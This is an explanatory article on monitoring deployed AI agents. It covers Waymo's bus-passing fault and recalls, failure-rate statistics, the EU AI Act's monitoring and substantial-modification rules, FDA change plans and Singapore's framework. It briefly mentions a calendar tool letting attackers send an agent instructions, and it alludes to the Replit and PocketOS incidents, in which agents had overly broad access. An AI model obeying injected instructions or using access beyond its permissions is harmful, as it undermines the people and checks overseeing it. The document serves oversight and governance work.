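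Eight months without a citation is good news, but the strength of this evidence depends on how many stopped buses the cars met. The period includes the summer holidays, and a violation is much less likely to lead to a citation if the bus has no camera. If Waymo's cars met 3,000 stopped buses with cameras, the rule of three would put an upper limit of 0.1 per cent on the violation rate. With 300, the limit would be 1 per cent. Publishing the number of encounters would make the claim much easier to assess.

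### How the average hid the fault

Waymo told The Independent that its cars had 12 times fewer crashes involving injuries to pedestrians than the human benchmark. This may be true, but it doesn't address the school district's complaint, because a car that illegally passes a stopped bus usually hits nobody and so doesn't appear in the crash statistics. Waymo reported no collisions from the fault.

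Even if the violations had begun to injure children, the fleet's average injury rate would hardly have changed at first. At two million miles a week, the fleet drove about 18 million miles between mid-September and 17 November, and at its usual rate it would have had about 12 injury crashes. If each of the 12 cited violations had a one-in-a-thousand chance of injuring a child, together they would add 0.012 expected injuries, or a tenth of one per cent of the total. That change would be too small to detect, but a car that drives past children getting off a bus is clearly unacceptable.

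The useful measure is how often the car leaves too early when it encounters a stopped bus. Waymo could set a separate limit for this rate and check it after each release. Human drivers' behaviour at the same buses would provide a baseline, although the five who passed the bus on 12 January suggest that matching human drivers would be a low standard.

Other faults also involved particular conditions. In 2026, NHTSA published two recalls of Waymo's software, one because it might drive into standing water on faster roads and the other because it might enter closed construction zones on freeways. In November, California barred Waymo from freeways. Days later, the company issued two more recalls, over closed freeway lanes and manual traffic control (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways*). Waymo's comparison with human drivers covers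 only surface streets, so its 95 per cent reduction in serious crashes is not evidence about freeways.

### Lessons for software agents

The refund shop can copy Waymo's response to the flooding and construction faults. While it worked on permanent fixes, Waymo tightened its weather limits and restricted freeway driving. This reduced the immediate risk but let the cars keep doing the work that had better evidence behind it. The shop could likewise send damaged-goods claims to staff and let the agent handle the rest.

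The shop needs to count opportunities for failure as well as failures. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) shows why with data on driverless car incidents. The monthly number of incidents rose very slightly while the number per million miles fell, although neither trend was statistically distinguishable from no change. The rate is approximate because the incidents came from several places and the miles only from California. Pan and colleagues point out that collections of AI incidents rarely record how much the systems were used, and suggest that registries publish measures of use such as hours of work or tool calls.

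No single measure of use suits software agents as well as miles suit cars. A mile is harder to drive in San Francisco than in a quiet suburb, but the basic job is the same, whereas changing an address and settling a disputed refund have little in common. If the shop keeps a separate record for each kind of task, many records will be too short to rule out a high failure rate. For rare and expensive tasks, such as a $5,000 refund, the shop may never collect enough cases and will have to rely on a person's approval or a firm spending limit.

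Evidence about software agents is also harder to pool. Waymo owns its fleet, knows which software each car runs and can update every car within weeks. Two companies using the same model may have different harnesses, so one company's clean record is weak evidence for the other. Software agents have the advantage that a team can test a new version on thousands of saved tasks before release, though this only helps if the tasks resemble the team's real work.

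The biggest difference is how easy failures are to notice. A deployed airbag is hard to miss, the law requires a report, and cameras on the buses caught violations that caused no crash. But a customer who receives an undeserved refund has little reason to complain. If staff and customers notice only one wrong refund in ten, 3,000 tasks without a reported failure support a limit no lower than 1 per cent on the failure rate. The shop could support the same limit by thoroughly checking 300 of those tasks, chosen at random, and finding no mistakes. It then wouldn't have to guess how many failures go unnoticed.

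## Legal duties to monitor and reassess: the EU AI Act and US medical-device rules

American regulators know about Waymo's crashes because the law requires operators to report them. The European Union's 2024 AI Act places similar duties on providers of AI systems it classifies as high-risk. They must monitor their systems after release, report serious incidents and repeat the original assessment after a major change. Most of the high-risk rules don't apply until December 2027, and many agents, including the refund agent, will fall outside them.

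### Which agents the rules cover

A system can be high-risk if it is a regulated product, such as a medical device, that needs an outside assessment, or a safety component of such a product. It can also be high-risk if its intended purpose appears in Annex III of the Act, which lists uses in eight areas, including employment, education, critical infrastructure and law enforcement. The list includes ranking job applicants but not issuing refunds or writing code. Driverless cars come under EU vehicle law, and only a few articles of the AI Act apply to them directly.

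The intended purpose is the use that the provider specifies in its instructions, sales materials and technical documents. According to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*, the European Commission's draft guidelines from May 2026 advise providers of multi-purpose agents to exclude high-risk uses consistently in all of these materials, because otherwise the high-risk duties will apply. Wilson Sonsini's *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High-Risk Under EU AI Act* (2026) adds that foreseeable misuse doesn't by itself become part of the intended purpose. The draft guidelines also treat several agents that contribute to one decision as a single system, so a company can't avoid the rules by splitting the ranking of applicants between agents.

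General assistants are harder to classify. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, describes a company that licenses an assistant for all its employees. Its recruiters still rank candidates themselves, but some use the assistant to summarise CVs and compare skills. It is unclear under the Act whether this makes the company the provider of a high-risk system. Classification is even harder when an agent takes up such work without anyone deciding to use it for hiring.

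### When the duties begin

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the main high-risk rules because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. These are the dates now in force.

| Date | What applies or falls due |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | Articles 72 and 73, on monitoring and incident reports |
| 2 September 2027 | The Commission's guidance on monitoring plans |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for the uses in Annex III |
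| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for regulated products |
| 2 August 2030 | Compliance by older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

The amendments postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, but they didn't postpone Articles 72 and 73, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* gives August 2026 as the start of incident reporting. Until the postponed rules apply, it is hard to see which systems the two articles could bind.

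The EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems don't apply to systems already on the market when the rules begin, unless their design later changes significantly or public authorities are meant to use them. This gives providers a reason to release early and then leave the design alone. An exempt agent could get worse for years as its users and their requests change, and the Act would not require its provider to check for the decline.

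### Monitoring, logs and incident reports

Suppose a software vendor sells an agent that reads job applications, ranks candidates and books interviews, and the refund shop uses it to hire staff. The vendor is the provider and the shop is the deployer.

The current law, as given on the European Commission's *Article 72* page, requires the vendor to run a monitoring system proportionate to the technology and its risks. The system must "actively and systematically" collect and analyse data on the agent's performance throughout its lifetime, so that the vendor can judge whether the agent still meets the requirements for high-risk systems. These requirements include accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity and human oversight. Where relevant, the vendor must also analyse how the agent interacts with other AI systems.

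The vendor has to base all this on a written monitoring plan, which is part of the agent's technical documentation. The Commission was originally supposed to adopt a binding template for the plan, but the 2026 amendments replaced that with guidance and a voluntary template, due three months before the Annex III rules begin. This gives vendors more flexibility, but those that wait for the template will have little time to build a baseline.

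Article 12 requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, and both the vendor and the shop must keep the logs they control for at least six months. Article 26 also requires the shop to follow the vendor's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the agent, and monitor how it works. If the shop has reason to think the agent poses a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must stop using the agent and tell the vendor and the national authority.

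A malfunction becomes a serious incident if it leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four kinds of harm:

- death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Hunton's *European Commission Opens Consultation on EU AI Act Serious Incident Guidance* reports that the Commission's draft guidance counts large drops in accuracy as possible malfunctions. But a drop in accuracy alone isn't enough to require a report. The vendor might have nothing to report if the hiring agent began ranking candidates almost at random, even though the shop would hire worse staff, but it would probably have to report the agent ranking women lower.

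The vendor must report the incident as soon as it establishes that the agent caused it or probably did. According to The Art of Service's *EU AI Act EUAI-Art.73*, the vendor has at most 15 days after learning of the incident, ten days if someone has died, and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The authority then has seven days to take appropriate measures. If the shop discovers the incident, it must tell the vendor immediately. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025) notes that under the draft guidance, the shop takes over the duty to report if the vendor doesn't answer within 24 hours.

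### What counts as a substantial modification

A high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment, which shows that it meets the requirements, after a "substantial modification". Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law, defines this as a change made after release that the provider didn't foresee or plan in the original assessment, and that either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or modifies the purpose for which the provider assessed the system. If the shop makes such a change to the vendor's agent, the shop becomes the provider and takes on the provider's duties.

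Changes that the provider planned and assessed in advance are therefore exempt. Article 43(4) explicitly exempts such changes in systems that keep learning after release, provided that the technical documentation describes them. But a change that goes beyond the planned limits could create risks that nobody has assessed.

A new purpose is the easiest change to classify. If the shop starts using the hiring agent to decide which employees to promote, the modification is very likely substantial. The classification is less clear if the vendor assessed the agent for entry-level jobs and the shop also uses it to fill management jobs. Schnurr asks for guidance on such expansions within a single listed use.

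Replacing the agent's model isn't a substantial modification if the vendor planned for it and the new model stays within the planned limits. Otherwise it depends on whether the replacement affects compliance, and the Act sets no threshold for that. It is unclear, for example, how to treat a new model that is more accurate on average but worse at judging older applicants. It is also unclear whether a change that only improves the agent "affects" its compliance.

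An edited system prompt can be just as uncertain. Schnurr lists prompts that unlock new capabilities among the changes that may affect compliance, which suggests that minor rewording doesn't count. But Anthropic's short instruction to limit the length of Claude's answers lowered coding quality, so the vendor can't classify an edit by its wording and has to test the edited agent first. Settings raise the same problem. If the shop lowers the score a candidate needs for an interview, different people get interviews even though the code hasn't changed.

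Adding a tool may be a substantial modification if the tool creates new risks or changes the agent's decisions. Adding one that judges candidates from video recordings probably is. A calendar tool for booking interviews doesn't affect how candidates are ranked, but if it lets the agent read invitations written by strangers, it gives attackers a new way to send the agent instructions. That could affect compliance with the cybersecurity requirement. The Act doesn't specify how large such a risk must be for the modification to count as substantial.

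The definition covers only changes to the AI system itself, so a new mix of applicants isn't a substantial modification, however much it lowers the agent's accuracy. Only the required monitoring can detect it. Schnurr gives a similar hospital example, in which one system estimates each patient's risk before surgery and another uses the estimate to set its alarms after surgery. An update within planned limits makes the first system more accurate for elderly patients. The second system then receives scores unlike those its maker tested it with and may miss patients who are getting worse, even though neither system has undergone a substantial modification.

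Small updates can also add up. If each of ten updates lowers accuracy by half a percentage point, none may look substantial, but together they lower it by five points. Schnurr suggests checking periodically whether a series of updates has become substantial as a whole. A provider can do this by comparing each release with both the previous release and the version it originally assessed.

The rules may also complicate staged rollouts, because the Act exempts testing before release but not testing in real-world conditions. If the vendor gives an updated hiring agent to 5 per cent of its customers, a regulator could treat this as research or as the release of a modified system. If the regulator treats it as a release, a substantial change would need a new assessment before the live test. The Act provides a regulated route for real-world tests of high-risk systems, but it involves a testing plan,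 registration and the informed consent of the people affected. The vendor can avoid most of this difficulty by replaying old applications in a closed copy of the system.

The European Commission's *Article 96* page confirms that the Commission must issue guidelines on substantial modification. The Commission had not yet issued them when Schnurr wrote in June 2026.

### Approving a change before making it

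The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which reviews many medical devices before they go on sale, has a more developed version of the exception for planned changes. A maker can submit a predetermined change control plan with its device. If the FDA authorises both, the maker can later make the planned changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan. According to *Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026), the FDA's guidance on these plans is final, but its wider guidance on managing AI devices over their lifetimes is still a draft.

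A plan first describes the specific changes the maker intends to make. A modification protocol then sets out the data, retraining method, tests, pass marks and release procedure. An impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change and explains how the protocol controls the risks.

Suppose a company sells software that flags brain scans with signs of bleeding, so that a radiologist looks at them sooner. Hospitals are about to buy a new type of scanner, and the plan describes one change, retraining the software on images from that scanner. The protocol requires a test on 400 scans that show bleeding, 200 from the old scanners and 200 from the new one, and the company may not train the software on any of them. The software must flag at least 189 scans in each set of 200, and no more than 10 per cent of a separate set of scans without bleeding.

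The impact assessment identifies two dangers. Retraining could make the software worse on the old scanners, and extra false alarms could delay care for other urgent patients. Testing the scanners separately addresses the first, and the limit on false alarms addresses the second.

The first retrained version catches 193 of the bleeds from the old scanners and 181 from the new one. It fails because 181 is below the pass mark, even though its combined rate is 93.5 per cent. The company adds more training images from the new scanner and tests the next version on fresh scans. This version catches 192 and 190, and it stays within the false alarm limit. The company records the results, updates its instructions and releases the new version to a few hospitals before the rest. It doesn't need to apply to the FDA again, but it would have to if it also wanted the software to detect tumours, because the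 plan doesn't cover that use.

A higher pass mark rejects more weak software but also more good software. With a pass mark of 189 out of 200, software that really catches 90 per cent of bleeds has only a 1.7 per cent chance of passing, but software that catches 95 per cent still fails three times in ten. A company that keeps retraining and retesting gets more chances to pass by luck. In ten attempts, each on fresh scans, the 90 per cent software has a 16 per cent chance of passing at least once. The protocol should therefore limit the number of attempts or raise the pass mark after each failure.

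The American arrangement's main advantage is that the FDA reads the plan first and can reject a vague one. The vendor of the hiring agent would assess its own product, since EU law requires outside assessment for few of the uses in Annex III. Schnurr points out that providers can choose how broadly to define their original assessment. A vendor might write that it will "replace the model with a better one from time to time", which would exempt almost any replacement from reassessment. A useful plan would name the kind of model, the tests and the largest acceptable drop in performance for each group of applicants.

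Advance planning also works only for changes that the maker controls, not for a fault in its model provider's servers or a secret change to a tool. Even a successful planned update needs monitoring afterwards, because 400 test scans may not represent next year's patients.

### Singapore's voluntary framework

In January 2026, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a voluntary Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI. It applies to agents in general, so it covers both the refund agent and the hiring agent. The framework recommends that companies limit an agent's access to tools and data from the start and decide which actions need a person's approval. It also recommends that they test agents before deployment, release them gradually, monitor them afterwards and tell users what the agents can do.

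This advice addresses the ways agents fail more directly than the EU's general requirements do. For example, limits on access would have helped in the Replit and PocketOS cases, whatever category of use their products fell under. But the framework has no penalty for companies that ignore it, and the companies most likely to follow it may already have been careful. A binding rule matters most for vendors that would otherwise skip monitoring to save money.

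### Cost, privacy and partial views

Repeated assessment takes time, and a small vendor has fewer customers to share the cost. Schnurr warns that a broad reading of "substantial modification" would discourage providers from improving their systems. Companies such as Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which would benefit from a narrow reading, supported or gave input to the series that includes Schnurr's paper. The concern is still reasonable, because a vendor might leave a known fault in place if every prompt edit required a full assessment.

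The law already reduces this cost, because monitoring only has to be proportionate and planned changes don't trigger a new assessment. Under the EU's general guide to product rules, a company also needn't repeat tests on aspects of a product that a modification doesn't affect. Many companies can afford the basic monitoring. Reviewing 200 decisions a week at three minutes each takes ten hours, which is a real expense for a small firm but a modest one for a vendor whose agent screens thousands of applicants.

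Logs also pose a privacy risk, because a job application contains a person's history and perhaps details of their health. The longer a company keeps its logs, the more personal data a leak could expose, but deleting them after the six-month minimum could remove the only record of how the agent used to behave. EU data protection law still applies to the logs. A sensible compromise is to keep version numbers, tool calls, decisions and summary measures longer than the applications, and to remove names where possible.

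Checking for discrimination may require especially sensitive data, such as ethnicity. The 2026 amendments let providers and deployers process such data to detect and correct bias, but only where strictly necessary. They must delete the data once they have corrected the bias, and they can't pass it to anyone else. The shop may be able to check its own applicants but not send their data to the vendor, which could combine it with data from other customers. If each customer has only 20 applicants from some group, each might miss a bias that would be obvious in the pooled data.

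The wider difficulty is that no single company sees everything. The vendor knows when it changed the prompt, but whether the new employees were any good is something the shop knows. Article 72 refers to data that deployers "may" provide. Schnurr finds no direct duty on someone who modifies a system to tell its original provider, and doubts that a company selling access to a general-purpose model could monitor all its customers' uses.

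Contracts can fill some of these gaps. The Act requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. The European Union's 2026 amendments explicitly included suppliers of AI models and made breaches of this duty punishable by fines. The vendor could use the agreement to require notice before any model change and prompt notice of server faults. It could also ask each customer for the results of a small sample of hiring decisions. But a small vendor may lack the bargaining power to get such terms from a large AI company.

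### Will the paperwork improve detection?

A company could write a monitoring plan, file it and still fail to notice that its agent had got worse. *Monitoring AI Systems In Production* (Gauci, 2026) argues that the EU requires monitoring even though, according to NIST AI 800-4, there are no validated methods or agreed measures for it. Research offers limited help. Mirto and colleagues reviewed 262 papers on validating agents and similar systems, and found that 105 deal mainly with behaviour and only 14 with whether evidence stays valid over time. The count doesn't measure the quality of the papers, and a single reviewer selected them, but the imbalance is large. Mirto and colleagues argue that teams using agents in hospitals already face this problem, because regulators expect evidence that the technical literature doesn't yet explain how to produce.

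The incident rules can't make up for weak monitoring. The 15-day limit starts when a company becomes aware of an incident, and a company that never checks its agent's decisions may not become aware of one.

Companies can do much better than nothing without a perfect method. Reviewing a random sample of decisions, keeping a running total of errors and planting known faults all work with current technology. The duty to document is also useful, because an investigator can't find the cause of a decline without knowing which version was running and when it changed. Article 72 requires providers to actively collect and analyse data, so a provider that writes a plan but doesn't carry it out breaks the law.

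Nobody knows yet whether authorities will enforce this, because the main high-risk rules don't apply yet. The Commission could make enforcement easier by adding an item to its voluntary template where providers state the smallest decline their monitoring can reliably detect and how long detection would take. The refund shop could state that its running total would take about three weeks, on average, to reveal a rise in the error rate from 2 to 4 per cent. An authority could test such an answer by planting errors in a copy of the review queue and counting how many the staff found.
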